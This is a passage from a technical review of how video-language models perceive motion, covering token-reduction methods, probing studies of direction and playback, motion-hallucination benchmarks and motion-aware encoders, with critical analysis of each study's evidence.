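All the designs so far encode every frame in full. In *DIVE WITH GRT*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) propose Gated Residual Tokenization (GRT), which skips patches before they reach the encoder. The idea comes from video compression, which stores an occasional complete frame and then only the changes. GRT calculates the changes itself instead of reading them from the video file.

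GRT needs no training and works in two stages:

1. It encodes the first frame of each scene completely. For every later frame, it compares each patch with the same patch in the previous frame, using a standard measure of visual similarity. It encodes only the patches whose similarity falls below a threshold.
2. It compares the complete frames of different scenes. If their tokens are similar enough, it averages them into one set and keeps the tokens of the changed patches from both scenes.

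The accompanying test, DIVE, uses YouTube lectures of at least 30 minutes. Zhang, He and colleagues added each lecture's subtitles to the video frames and asked models which subtitle appeared in a given segment. GPT-3.5 rated the answers from 0 to 5. GRT, with a language model of 0.5 billion parameters, averaged 2.50. LLaVA-OneVision scored 2.01 at the same size and 1.70 at 7 billion parameters.

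Ratings on DIVE rose with the frame rate, but the rates ranged from one frame every few hours to 1 fps, Gemini's default. Subtitles are also static text, so a single frame shows each one in full. DIVE therefore shows that a model misses text when it skips frames, but it provides no evidence about fast motion.

In GRT, skipping unchanged patches raised accuracy from 11.5% to 14.5%, but adding scene merging lowered it to 12.6%. At 1 fps, skipping patches removed only 10% of the tokens. Scene merging removed most of the rest, leaving 14% of the original number.

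GRT's rule for skipping patches can miss small movements. GRT shrinks frames to 224 by 224 pixels, which reduces the thumb's 12-pixel shift to about 2 pixels. At 30 fps the shift takes six frames, so the thumb moves only about a third of a pixel from one frame to the next. Every step could be too small to cross the threshold, and the model would then never receive the thumb's new position. A higher frame rate makes this more likely.

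### Slow and fast streams

Slow-fast designs keep two versions of the video, an idea that comes from action recognition, according to *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026). In *VideoLoom* (2026), one version has a few detailed frames with C tokens each, and the other has many coarse frames with C ÷ R² tokens each, where R is the downsampling factor for both width and height.

For the clapping clip at 640 by 360 pixels, C is 299. One detailed frame a second uses 2,990 tokens, and ten coarse frames a second with R = 4 add about 1,870. The total of roughly 4,860 is a sixth of the 29,900 tokens needed for ten full frames a second. The coarse stream has a frame of every contact, but each coarse token covers 224 by 224 pixels of the original picture, and the thumb shifts by about 5% of that width. The design therefore suits brief events that are large in the picture and does little for small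 ones.

*Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that adapts to the content. The first frame is detailed. A later frame becomes coarse, with 30% of the tokens, if its patches are more than 95% similar to those of the latest detailed frame. Otherwise it becomes the new detailed frame. Gradual changes add up because each frame is compared with the latest detailed one, so slow drift doesn't go undetected as it can in GRT. A moving thumb still changes very little of the picture, though, so its frames would probably stay coarse.

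*Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* notes that frames with unequal numbers of tokens disrupt the position codes that models use to reason about time, and that fixing this usually takes extra training.

### The case for dropping repeated tokens

EchoPrune rests on the observation that successive frames are mostly alike. If the previous frame predicts a token well, Li, Wu and colleagues call the token a temporal echo and treat it as safe to drop. Their method needs no training and gives each token a score:

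score = relevance − (similarity in place + similarity to reconstruction)

A visual token's relevance is its highest similarity to any token in the question. Similarity in place is its similarity to the token at the same position in the previous frame. The reconstruction is a blend of tokens from the previous frame, with more weight on those most similar to the current token. LLaVA-OneVision blends the surrounding 3×3 block of tokens, while the Qwen models use the whole previous frame. The method ranks the tokens from all frames together and keeps as many as the budget allows.

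Merging visual tokens over time lets a model process far more frames for the same number of tokens. The next table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on five general benchmarks, with a token budget equal to 16 full frames.

| Frames | Tokens kept (%) | Random choice (%) | EchoPrune (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| 64 | 25 | 52.7 | 54.5 |
| 160 | 10 | 52.4 | 55.6 |
| 320 | 5 | 52.4 | 55.6 |

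Even random dropping beat the 16 full frames, so most tokens in these videos are dispensable. EchoPrune added another two to three points. Discarding similar tokens also helped in *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (2026), where performance fell without the comparison between frames.

The saving does not extend to the encoder, which still processes every frame. On 160 frames, EchoPrune cut LLaVA-OneVision's time to the first word from 4.4 to 2.1 seconds, but encoding took 1.6 seconds with or without it.

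### The risk to small changes

These benchmarks are a poor test of motion. They include Video-MME and EgoSchema, whose typical questions a person can answer from one frame every few seconds. EchoPrune's formula may also handle small movements badly. If the thumb moves by a fifth of a token's width, the new token closely resembles the old one, so both similarities are high and the token gets a low score unless its relevance to the question raises it. If an object moves by a whole token, the content at that position changes but is still easy to reconstruct from neighbouring tokens, so one of the two similarities stays high. The formula also compares the encoder's vectors, which may already have lost the small change.

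*PURA* (2026) also points out that methods which compare tokens across the whole video can treat similar-looking tokens from different events as duplicates. The thirty palm contacts in the example clip look almost the same, and a model that keeps only one of them cannot count them. EchoPrune largely avoids this problem by comparing each frame only with the one before. *InfoMerge* (2026) notes that camera movement and lighting changes also make similarity unreliable, because they alter tokens where nothing of interest has happened.

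Li, Wang and colleagues measured how much merging tokens hurts performance on small objects. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B videos of indoor activities at 2 fps and asked when a described action starts and ends. Scores measure how much the predicted period overlaps with the true one, and 100 is a perfect match. On 854 questions about objects that fill less than 1% of the picture, the model scored 53.1 when it kept all its tokens. The right-hand columns show results with a fix the team developed.

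| Method | 12.5% kept | 25% kept | 12.5% kept, repaired | 25% kept, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the tokens that changed most (DTD) | 34.9 | 47.6 | 50.2 | 51.8 |
| Keeps tokens unlike earlier ones (STC-Pruner) | 36.0 | 48.1 | 49.6 | 50.9 |
| Merges similar tokens (ToMe) | 36.6 | 48.3 | 48.5 | 50.2 |
| Keeps changes, merges the rest (CoverFold) | 45.6 | 49.9 | 50.3 | 51.9 |

Dropping three quarters of the tokens lowered scores by three to six points. Dropping seven eighths lowered them by 16 to 18 points for the established methods, including DTD, which prioritizes change. CoverFold, the team's own method, lost fewer points. It reserves 40% of its visual tokens for the largest changes, chooses the others to represent the rest of the picture, and blends similar discarded tokens into them.

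### Moving the evidence into timestamps

Newer models receive timestamps as text between frames. When a system keeps only 12.5% of the tokens, timestamps and their markers take up almost half of what remains, leaving about nine of 132 visual tokens per step. Li, Wang and colleagues use these timestamps to hold visual evidence that would otherwise be lost.

Their method, Timestamp Evidence Consolidation, also needs no training. The tokens to be discarded enter the language model with the kept ones but pass through only the first 18 of its 36 layers. In those layers, the kept tokens can attend to the tokens to be discarded from the current step and the three before it. The method then deletes the tokens to be discarded, and the kept ones continue through the remaining layers with any information they gained.

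Several checks support this account. On the full set of questions, CoverFold scored 49.1 without the method and 53.1 with it, compared with 56.0 using all tokens. The score was 52.5 when only timestamps and their markers could read the discarded tokens, and 50.5 when only visual tokens could. When the researchers replaced the discarded tokens with others from half a video away, the score fell to 29.4, so the tokens' content matters, not just their number. With a single visual token per step, the method raised the score from 24.2 to 50.6.

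After an hour of video, each step took 165 milliseconds with the method, 154 milliseconds without it, and 4.4 seconds with the full set of tokens. Memory use was 14 GiB instead of 57 GiB. The gain was smaller on questions about long videos, at 0.75 points on LongVideoBench.

The method can pass on only what the encoder's tokens contain. Qwen3-VL merges frames in pairs before the method runs, and at 2 fps a palm contact usually happens between frames. The results are therefore good evidence that heavy compression loses small objects and that a model can recover most of them, but they don't extend to fast movements.

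## From a motion signal to a correct answer

Moment-Video's annotators judged that the frames given to a model contained enough evidence to answer many of the questions, but the models still got most of those wrong. The vision encoder or the merging step may have lost the evidence, or the language model may have received it and failed to use it. To tell these cases apart, researchers use linear probes like those used to test for camera motion in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

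### What a linear probe can prove

A linear probe takes a vector h from a model whose weights stay fixed and gives each possible answer d a score:

score of d = w_d · h + b_d

Here w_d is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b_d is a constant. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers find the weights that work best on labelled videos and then measure accuracy on new ones.

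High probe accuracy on new videos shows that the vector contains the information and that a weighted sum can extract it, but not that the model uses it. Low accuracy is weaker evidence, because extracting the information may take a more complicated calculation, or the researchers may have averaged it away while preparing the probe's input.

The probe's input also affects what a high score means. If researchers join the vectors of several frames end to end, the probe can compare the frames itself, even if the model never does.

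### Directional motion blindness

In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models on a very simple motion question. In each of 6,000 clips, one shape, such as a circle or a square, moves left, right, up or down at constant speed over an artificial background. The model gets eight frames and chooses among the four directions, listed in random order. LLaVA-Video-7B, the open model they studied most closely, could name the object's colour but not its direction. The researchers then trained probes at several stages of the same model.

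| Source of the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder's output | 99.8 |
| Probe on the projector's output | 96.5 |
| Probe on the visual tokens inside the language model | 98.1 |
| Probe at the answer position | 95.3 |
| The model's own answer | 27.6 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 |

The model computes the first token of its answer from the vector at the answer position, which is the last position in the input sequence. Lee and colleagues call the difference between what a probe can read at this position and what the model answers the "direction binding gap". In their account, information about the direction reaches this position, but the model fails to connect it to the right option.

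The answer format did not cause the failure. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 27.8% when it had to pick a word instead of a letter, and 19.7% when it answered freely. Labelling the edges of the picture "left", "right", "up" and "down" and prompting the model to reason step by step raised the score to only 34.7%.

In all nine open models probed, the probe was more accurate than the model's own answers by over 30 points. The gap was smallest in Qwen3-VL-4B, where the probe reached 97.8% and the model 66.6%. Size helped somewhat, as Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 69.5% and the 7B version 45.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 58.1% and GPT-4o 46.6%, but newer models have since replaced both.

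### How the probes combine frames

LLaVA-Video's encoder, SigLIP, processes every frame separately, so none of its vectors can contain a direction of motion. Lee and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from the 99.8% that the encoder preserves the direction.

Their protocol does not specify how the probe combines the eight frames, but the score rules out a plain average. A clip and its reverse have the same average, so a probe given only the average could tell horizontal from vertical movement but would have to guess between left and right. It would be correct only about half the time. The probe therefore almost certainly received the frames in order.

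A probe that receives the frames in order can compute the direction itself. Suppose one number in each frame's vector rises as the circle moves right, from 2 in the first frame to 8 in the last. A probe that gives the first frame a weight of −1 and the last a weight of +1 outputs 6 for this clip and −6 for the same clip in reverse. It uses only the circle's position in each frame, which it could read just as well from eight unrelated photographs.

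Two probes of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder suggest how much the result depends on the probing method. Both classified clips as playing forwards or backwards, so guessing gives 50%. Sethuraman and colleagues averaged the patches within each pair of frames, joined the averages in order and reached 73.1%. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* used an attentive probe, which takes a learned weighted average over all the patches of all the frames, and reached 50.7%. This average ignores frame order, so the probe could hardly have done better. The studies used different videos, which may account for part of the difference.

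The result at the answer position is much better evidence. The probe gets a single vector there and has no frames to compare, so the language model must already have combined information from several frames. The vector may contain the start and end positions instead of the direction, but either would be enough to answer the question.

Even this signal may not extend far beyond simple shapes. Lee and colleagues trained a probe on the projector's output for these clips of plain shapes, then tested it on clips with photographed objects, photographed backgrounds or both. Its accuracy fell to 42.8% on average, and to 28.5% when both the object and the background came from photographs.

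### Why camera motion can still be missing

Probes for camera motion in Qwen2.5-VL-7B never got above 39.3%, but the direction of a moving shape could be read at the model's answer position with 95.8% accuracy. These results are compatible because the two tasks need different calculations.

When one shape crosses a plain background, little else changes, so subtracting its first position from its last gives the direction. In a camera pan, the whole picture slides and each clip shows a different scene, so no fixed set of numbers represents position. The probe would have to find the same detail in two frames and compare its positions, which a weighted sum cannot do.

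Averaging the patches made the task even harder. Sethuraman and colleagues generated pans with software that wraps the image, so whatever leaves on one side returns on the other. Every frame contains nearly the same patches in different places, and their average barely changes. An encoder can therefore preserve a shape's position accurately in its patches, while their average gives a linear probe almost no information about camera motion.

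Some models lose the signal at the projector. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* used InternVideo2, a video encoder that relates frames to one another. A probe could read playback direction from the encoder with 81.1% accuracy. The researchers connected the encoder to a language model through different projectors and trained each version on forward and reversed clips. With a Q-Former, which compresses the video into a fixed number of learned query tokens, accuracy stayed near 50%. With a simple projector that kept all 16 time steps separate, it reached 95.1%, compared with 89.2% for people.

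At a budget of 256 tokens, keeping 16 time steps with 16 tokens each gave 92.0%, while keeping four time steps with 64 tokens each gave 78.8%. The extra detail in each time step did not make up for having fewer of them.

### Training on direction

A model may fail to connect a direction to an answer because few of its training examples require this. Lee and colleagues searched LLaVA-Video-178K, a training set of 5.7 million questions and answers, for the words "left", "right", "up" and "down", and found 802,700 matches. They then used GPT-4o to pick out the matches that required knowing the direction of a movement. This left 51,776, or 0.91% of the whole set. In three other training sets, the share was between 0.77% and 1.89%.

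These figures are probably too high. In a check on 5,000 pairs from another training set, GPT-4o found 87.5% of the pairs about direction, but only 19.1% of the pairs it accepted were about direction. With the same error rates, the true share in LLaVA-Video-178K would be about 0.2%. But the search would have missed questions that use other words, such as "clockwise" or "towards the camera".

To test whether training on motion helps, the team generated MoDirect-Inst, a set of 100,000 clips of moving and still shapes with questions about them. They trained LLaVA-Video-7B's projector and a small set of added weights in the language model, and left the encoder unchanged. Accuracy on new clips of the same kind rose from 27.6% to 99.7%. This is better evidence than the probe results that the encoder's tokens contained the information the model needed, because the model itself learned to use it.

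The skill transferred only partly. Accuracy fell to 81.1% for photographed objects on artificial backgrounds, 75.3% for shapes on photographed backgrounds and 61.0% for photographed objects on photographed backgrounds.

To find out why, Lee and colleagues computed a "concept vector" for each direction. The leftward vector, for example, is the average vector at the answer position for leftward clips, minus the average for all clips of the same kind. For a given direction, the concept vectors from different kinds of clip pointed almost the same way, but they were shorter for more complex pictures. In one layer, the length fell from 28.9 for plain shapes to 14.2 for photographed objects on photographed backgrounds.

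To test whether a weak signal causes the errors, the team strengthened the signal in the harder clips to match its level for plain shapes, which raised accuracy by up to 15.5 points. But they used the correct direction to decide which signal to strengthen. Pushing a model towards the right answer should raise accuracy under almost any explanation, so the experiment adds little evidence that a weak signal is the cause.

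### DeltaDirect

The remedy that Lee and colleagues propose, DeltaDirect, adds a training exercise at the projector. It has four steps:

1. Subtract the projector's output for each frame from its output for the next, patch by patch, and average over all N patches: δ_t = (1/N) × Σ (F_t+1[n] − F_t[n]).
2. Take the true movement of the object's centre c, which the software that generated the clip recorded, and scale it to length 1: m_t = (c_t+1 − c_t) ÷ ‖c_t+1 − c_t‖. A move to the right becomes (1, 0) and a move to the left becomes (−1, 0), whatever the speed.
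3. Predict the movement from the difference with a single linear layer: m̂_t = Wδ_t + b.
4. Add the average squared error between m̂_t and m_t to the usual training loss, which measures how well the model predicts the words of the answer.

This training pushes the projector to turn a change of position into a consistent change in its output. The team then discards the linear layer, so the finished model takes the same input and runs at the same speed as before. The next table gives LLaVA-Video-7B's accuracy. The last three rows are for real footage, which the model did not see in this training.

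| Test | Guessing (%) | Original model (%) | After synthetic clips (%) | With DeltaDirect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, artificial background | 25 | 27.6 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Photographed objects, artificial background | 25 | 23.4 | 81.1 | 85.5 |
| Shapes, photographed background | 25 | 26.9 | 75.3 | 86.1 |
| Photographed objects and background | 25 | 25.8 | 61.0 | 72.5 |
| Hands pushing or pulling objects (SSv2) | 50 | 52.2 | 72.0 | 80.7 |
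| People walking, jogging or running (KTH) | 50 | 50.3 | 67.9 | 74.6 |
| Mixed motion questions (TOMATO) | 19 | 26.8 | 35.8 | 38.1 |

The average over the four synthetic tests rose from 25.9% to 85.9%, and over the three real ones from 43.1% to 64.5%. Most of the gain came from the synthetic clips alone. DeltaDirect contributed 6.6 points on the synthetic tests and 5.9 on the real ones.

The extra gain from DeltaDirect also depends on the model. It raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's average over all seven tests by only 0.8 points and lowered mPLUG-Owl3-7B's from 86.6% to 85.2%, so the claim that it helps every model tested is wrong. The synthetic clips improved all three models by a wide margin and are the more dependable part of the remedy.

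The position of the exercise also matters. Although the gap appears at the answer position, applying the same exercise there left accuracy on the synthetic tests at 27.7%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the exercise interferes there with how the model forms its answer.

The benefits for motion in general are small. LLaVA-Video-7B's score on MotionBench went from 56.0% to 56.3%, and its average over four benchmarks of fine detail rose by 1.2 points. The training can also make descriptions too specific. In one case, the model described a hand placing cheese on a sandwich as moving clockwise, which the video does not clearly show.

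Every clip in the synthetic tests shows one object travelling at least a set minimum distance, with no camera movement or movement in depth. The study is therefore good evidence about how models link a visible movement to a word, but it provides little evidence about how they perceive a twitch or a flash. Training and testing with 32 frames instead of eight lowered DeltaDirect's average over the seven tests from 76.7% to 71.3%.

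### Reversed videos and missing segments

A model may also give the wrong answer because it has learned what usually happens. Sethuraman and colleagues tested this with videos of events that don't happen as they normally would. In one, a melting candle is shown in reverse, so it grows taller, but the model still describes it as melting.

They also used probes to track the direction of playback through Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Probe accuracy was 73.1% after the encoder and 71.3% after the projector. Inside the language model, it was 67.9% at layer 9, 51.4% at layer 18 and 53.0% at layer 26. They conclude that the later layers override the signal with expectations about events.

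The drop is consistent with that account but doesn't prove it, because inside the language model the probe read only the last visual token. By the later layers, the model could have moved the information to other positions, such as the answer position, where Lee and colleagues found direction information in similar models.

Researchers also tested models on altered videos of household activities. Some changes were visible in single frames, such as an inserted object or a shift in colour. Others affected only time, such as shuffled frames, mixed scenes or a cut of several seconds. Each model described the video, judged whether anything was abnormal and answered a question about the change. GPT-4o-mini graded the results. In a separate test, the researchers removed an action from a video and asked which of four sequences the video showed.

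| | Changes visible in a frame (%) | Changes in time (%) | Missing action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.0 | 97.0 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.3 | 30.6 | 70 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.8 | 9.3 | 64 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 68.4 | 3.1 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.2 | 2.8 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.3 | 2.9 | 32 |

Larger Qwen models were much better at noticing changes within frames but no better at noticing changes over time. On multiple-choice questions about a removed action, Gemini 2.5 Pro came fairly close to people. But only 38% of its video summaries correctly left out that action, compared with 78% of people's summaries.

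The human scores on missing actions come from only 100 videos, and they show that some omissions are hard to notice. The 40-point gap in the summaries is still too large to explain that way.

### Outcomes that the video never shows

*MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models report human movements that are absent from a video. It has 11,306 clips, averaging 8.3 seconds, and 40,493 questions. Ten open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters received 32 frames per clip, or nearly four frames a second for a clip of average length.

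The hardest part uses 11 kinds of movement with a predictable ending, such as diving or the long jump. Chen and colleagues cut each clip just before the outcome and asked two separate questions about it. For a dive, for example, they asked whether the video shows someone entering the water and whether it shows no one entering the water. Asking both catches models that answer "yes" to everything. Random guessing would get 50% of the questions right, and both questions about a clip right 25% of the time.

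| Model | Complete clips (%) | Cut clips (%) | Both questions right, cut clips (%) | Descriptions that invent the outcome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsier2-7B | 98.4 | 30.1 | 29.1 | 5.7 |
| Perception-LM-8B | 83.4 | 37.4 | 22.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.7 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 57.0 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 56.9 | 48.7 | 6.8 | 54.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 99.8 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 66.2 |

InternVL3-8B was nearly perfect on complete clips because it almost always reported the outcome, whether or not the clip showed it. MiniCPM-V-4.5's two scores on the cut clips imply that it contradicted itself on about 84% of them, even though its performance looks close to guessing. Tarsier2-7B rarely described an outcome that was not shown, but it usually confirmed one when asked, so the question itself seems to trigger much of this model's error.

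A diving experiment shows that a general habit of agreeing is not the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues cut the dives at different points and asked Qwen3-VL-8B the same questions about the entry into the water, which comes only near the end of a dive. The model answered 80.4% of the questions correctly when the clip showed only the first 10% of the dive, 27.6% at 30%, 5.9% at 50% and 0.5% at 70%. As the take-off became clearer, its answers changed from denying the entry to asserting it.

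Familiar combinations of actions and objects had a similar effect. When asked about an action that was absent from the clip, Qwen3-VL-8B was 57.3% accurate for actions that rarely go with the object shown and 22.9% accurate for those that most commonly do. So a model that reports a hand picking up a cup may have perceived the movement, or only the cup.

### Comparing two performances

*MotionHalluc* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2026) uses subtler movements, in pairs of videos of people doing the same fitness exercise. Annotators wrote short corrections that would make the first person's movement more like the second's, such as bending the legs more. In one task, the model judges whether a correction is valid, and the researchers then swap the two videos, which makes the same correction wrong. A model that judges only whether the correction sounds sensible does well in the original order and badly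 after the swap.

Guo and colleagues tested five models at 4 fps and also tried giving them measurements of the movement as text. To produce these measurements, their software reconstructs each person's skeleton in three dimensions, aligns the two performances in time, and uses the wording of the correction to choose which joint angles or distances to measure.

| Model | Original order (%) | Swapped (%) | Original, with measurements (%) | Swapped, with measurements (%) |
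|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.5 | 38.7 | 81.8 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 90.1 | 38.1 | 87.0 | 79.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 73.1 | 41.3 | 71.8 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 48.4 | 71.8 | 45.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.4 | 1.9 | 99.4 | 0.0 |

Without measurements, all five models did worse after the swap, and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 accepted nearly every correction in either order. The measurements largely removed the problem for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-Plus but did little for the three smaller models. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 still accepted every correction even with the evidence in writing, so poor perception can't be the only cause of its errors.

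The improvement came from the measurements. Across the benchmark's three tasks, which also cover body parts and the timing of movements, Qwen3.5-Plus averaged 71.3% without help and 70.8% when the text only named the joints to look at. It averaged 83.7% with the measurements and 83.0% with exact motion-capture data. The model could evidently reason from a joint angle when given one, but could not reliably extract the angle from the video.

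This differs from LLaVA-Video-7B's failure with moving shapes, where the direction was readable at the answer position. A shape crossing the picture produces a much larger signal than a slightly deeper squat.

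## Encoders and training data built for motion

Qwen3.5-Plus could judge a squat when given joint angles measured by software, but it could not reliably estimate them from the video. Some developers address this weakness by building encoders that compare frames before the language model receives any input. Others train models on examples whose answers depend on the movement.

### How an encoder can compute over time

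A filter in an image encoder multiplies the pixels in a small region by learned weights and adds up the results. A filter that spans several frames does the same with a small block of video. Suppose one covers two neighbouring squares in two frames, A and B:

output = (left in A) − (right in A) − (left in B) + (right in B)

A motion filter can output 2 for an object moving from left to right, −2 for one moving from right to left, and 0 for one that stays still. Each filter covers only a few pixels and frames, so networks stack many layers of them to follow longer movements.

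Attention can also work across frames, which lets a model match a patch showing the thumb to the thumb in an earlier frame, even in a different place. This takes more computation. For N frames with K patches each, attention within frames takes N × K² comparisons per layer, and attention across all frames takes (N × K)². With eight frames of 1,196 patches, that is 11 million comparisons within frames and 92 million across all frames. Another variant compares each patch only with the same position in the other frames. It adds about 77,000 comparisons here, but it cannot directly match an object that has moved to another patch.

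Some networks split the work between two pathways, one for appearance and one for movement. Researchers tried most of these ideas between 2014 and 2019 for action recognition, which means labelling a clip with an action such as "diving". The two-stream network of 2014 ran one network on a single frame and another on a stack of optical-flow maps, then combined their scores. *Fine-grained Human Motion Understanding with Language Models* (Markhorst, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts networks such as TSM, which picked up short-term cues from sparsely sampled frames, with C3D and I3D, which ran filters over dense blocks of video. SlowFast (2019) processed a few frames in a slow pathway and eight times as many in a fast one. The fast pathway had an eighth as many channels (numbers per position), so it took about a fifth of the network's computation. All of these networks chose from a fixed list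 of labels and could not answer questions in words.

### Encoders that learn by predicting video

V-JEPA 2 learns from video without captions. During training, the network receives a clip with parts hidden and predicts the vectors that represent those parts from the visible ones. Predicting a hidden hand requires some record of where the hand was going, so this training reinforces information about movement, which training to match pictures to captions mostly does not.

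The encoder cannot answer questions by itself, so *V-JEPA 2* (2025) connects it to a language model through a small projector and trains the combined model on captioned images and videos. In the controlled setup, every encoder gets the same language model, Qwen2-7B, and the same 18 million training pairs, so differences in scores come mainly from the encoder. The larger setup uses Llama 3.1 8B and 88.5 million pairs. Comparing that system with another developer's model reveals little about the encoder, because the language model and the data differ too.

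A model can also fail to use what its encoder captures. In *V-JEPA-LM*, a linear probe read speed from V-JEPA's vectors with 87% accuracy, while a video-language model answered the same items at chance level. The paper's explanation is that training captions and questions name only a few attributes of a clip, so the language model learns to retrieve only those.

The same study found that V-JEPA's vectors encode change along a set of directions that all videos share, so one fixed set of weights can read it from different clips. SigLIP, which encodes frames one by one, has no such shared directions. This fits the earlier result for LLaVA-Video, which uses SigLIP, where a probe trained on the direction in which plain shapes moved fell almost to chance accuracy on photographs.

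To make the language model use this information, the V-JEPA-LM team altered public videos so that the right answer depends on the alteration. For example, a clip and a sped-up copy could show the same person doing the same thing in the same room, with different right answers only because the speed differs. The team also balanced the answers so that a model gains nothing by guessing from appearance.

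The models use relatively little data and computation. The team trained them in one stage on 4.53 million samples, with 32 visual tokens per frame. Other open models used 9 to 172 million samples and an average of 64 to 256 tokens per frame. The version with 4 billion parameters averaged 72.1 on eleven video benchmarks, compared with 61.1 for the best open model of its size and 64.8 for the best open model with 8 billion. These scores are for whole systems, so the altered videos may account for as much of the lead as the encoder does.

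Training on prediction does not guarantee sensitivity to every kind of motion. V-JEPA 2 scored close to chance on SpookyBench's hidden shapes, although resizing the frames had removed much of the pattern.

### Several frames in one picture

Developers can also add attention across frames to an existing image encoder. Through-Encoder Fusion does this within groups of frames and performs modestly better than plain averaging.

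*V-LynX* (Park, Lee and Sohn, 2026) gets a similar effect by rearranging the input. It shrinks four successive frames to half their width and height and tiles them into one image. The image encoder, SigLIP, processes the four frames together, so patches from different frames can attend to each other. Encoding the tiled image takes no more compute than encoding one ordinary frame.

The language model receives this stream along with the ordinary frames. Park and colleagues keep the original encoder frozen and add a small set of weights that act only on the tiled pictures. They train these weights without questions or captions, bringing the encoder's attention and the average and spread of its tokens closer to those for ordinary video. They then train a second set of added weights, in the language model, on 114,000 questions and answers.

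The table gives accuracy for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. PAVE is an earlier method that processes the extra frames with a separate video encoder.

| Version | Video-MME (%) | MVBench (%) | Fine-grained pose, part of MVBench (%) | MLVU (%) | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.2 | 56.7 | 53.0 | 64.7 | None |
| With PAVE | 59.9 | 58.0 | 54.5 | 67.0 | 500.5 million |
| With V-LynX | 62.7 | 61.2 | 54.0 | 68.4 | 195.0 million |

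The gains were larger for the 0.5-billion-parameter version, which rose from 44.0% to 52.8% on Video-MME. But the original models were not trained on the 114,000 questions, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained on them without the extra frames. Park and colleagues did include such a control when they added sound instead of frames. On the audio-visual benchmark AVQA, ordinary training alone raised the small model from 77.4% to 86.4%, and V-LynX reached 93.1%. Training could therefore explain a good part of the gains on video as well.

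People can verify typical answers on Video-MME and MVBench from less than one frame per second of video, so higher scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence that a model perceives fast motion better.

Tiling shrinks the frames, which loses detail and makes small movements harder to detect. In a 640 by 360 frame, the thumb in the clapping clip shifts by 6 pixels before tiling and 3 after. Park and colleagues say this shrinking is why V-LynX trails PAVE on fine-grained pose, the only result in the table where it does. The gap is only half a point, so it is weak evidence for this explanation.

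### Attention maps from a video generator

A model that generates video from text has to put each described movement in the right place at the right time. Its attention maps record how strongly each word relates to each part of each frame. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MotionEnhancer*, use these maps as a training target for video-language models. Their generator, CogVideoX-1.5-5B, is a diffusion model, which makes a video by removing noise in steps. The method has four stages:

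1. Run the generator in reverse on a real video for five steps, which turns the video into noise. Then run it forwards for five steps and save the attention maps.
2. Keep the half of the attention heads that most consistently link a place in one frame to the same place in other frames.
3. Score each word by its average attention plus the average size of the change in its attention between frames, and keep the top half. In one example, "bow" and "lowering" passed and "the" and "glasses" did not. "Man" passed too, so the filter removes irrelevant words but does not isolate verbs.
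4. Train the video-language model on questions, with an added penalty for the difference between its own attention maps and the generator's.

Extracting the maps takes 20 to 30 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, and other models can reuse them. The finished model runs without the generator, so answering takes the same amount of compute as before. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at 1 fps.

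| Training | MotionBench (%) | FAVOR-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 52.8 | 42.6 |
| 25,000 examples, no selection of heads or words | 54.8 | 44.8 |
| 25,000 examples, full method | 57.0 | 46.9 |
| 133,000 ordinary motion questions | 55.7 | 47.1 |

About half of the gain on MotionBench, 2.2 points, depends on selecting heads and words. The source of the rest is unclear. Xu and colleagues describe the run without selection as trained only on the 25,000 examples, but also as aligned with the generator's unfiltered maps, so it is not a clean test of training without the generator. Using more data alone also brought most of the benefit. The MotionBench figure is more reliable than the FAVOR-Bench scores for the 133,000 questions, which match those of a different run to two decimal places, suggesting a copying error.

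Performance depends heavily on the quality of the maps. With two steps instead of five, the score on FAVOR-Bench fell to 24.0%, far below that of the untrained model. Ten steps raised it to 49.0% but took more computation.

The model's score on camera motion improved the most, from 35.6% to 47.3% on MotionBench, but camera motion accounts for only about a tenth of the questions. Its repetition counting score hardly changed (30.8% to 31.5%), as one would expect from a model that still gets one frame per second. On SEED-Bench, a general benchmark, its score fell from 77.5% to 75.9% on image questions and rose from 61.3% to 62.1% on video questions. InternVL3-8B lost only 0.4 points on the image questions after the same training.

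### Body joints as input

Markhorst and colleagues separate movement from appearance by giving the language model skeleton data. Software finds a person's joints in each frame, and a small network turns each pose into a single vector. Their model, FiGMo, receives these vectors with the time written before each one, as in "Time: 0.03 s". At 30 poses a second, its limit of 800 poses covers almost 27 seconds. Encoding those 800 frames as 640 by 360 images would take about 239,000 visual tokens.

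A one-shot action test on NTU RGB+D 120, a dataset of recorded human actions, measured the value of each input. The model trained on 100 kinds of action, saw one example of each of 20 new kinds, and then had to recognise those new kinds. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Input | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Motion alone (detected joints) | 69.2 |
| Video alone | 66.8 |
| Motion and video | 77.4 |

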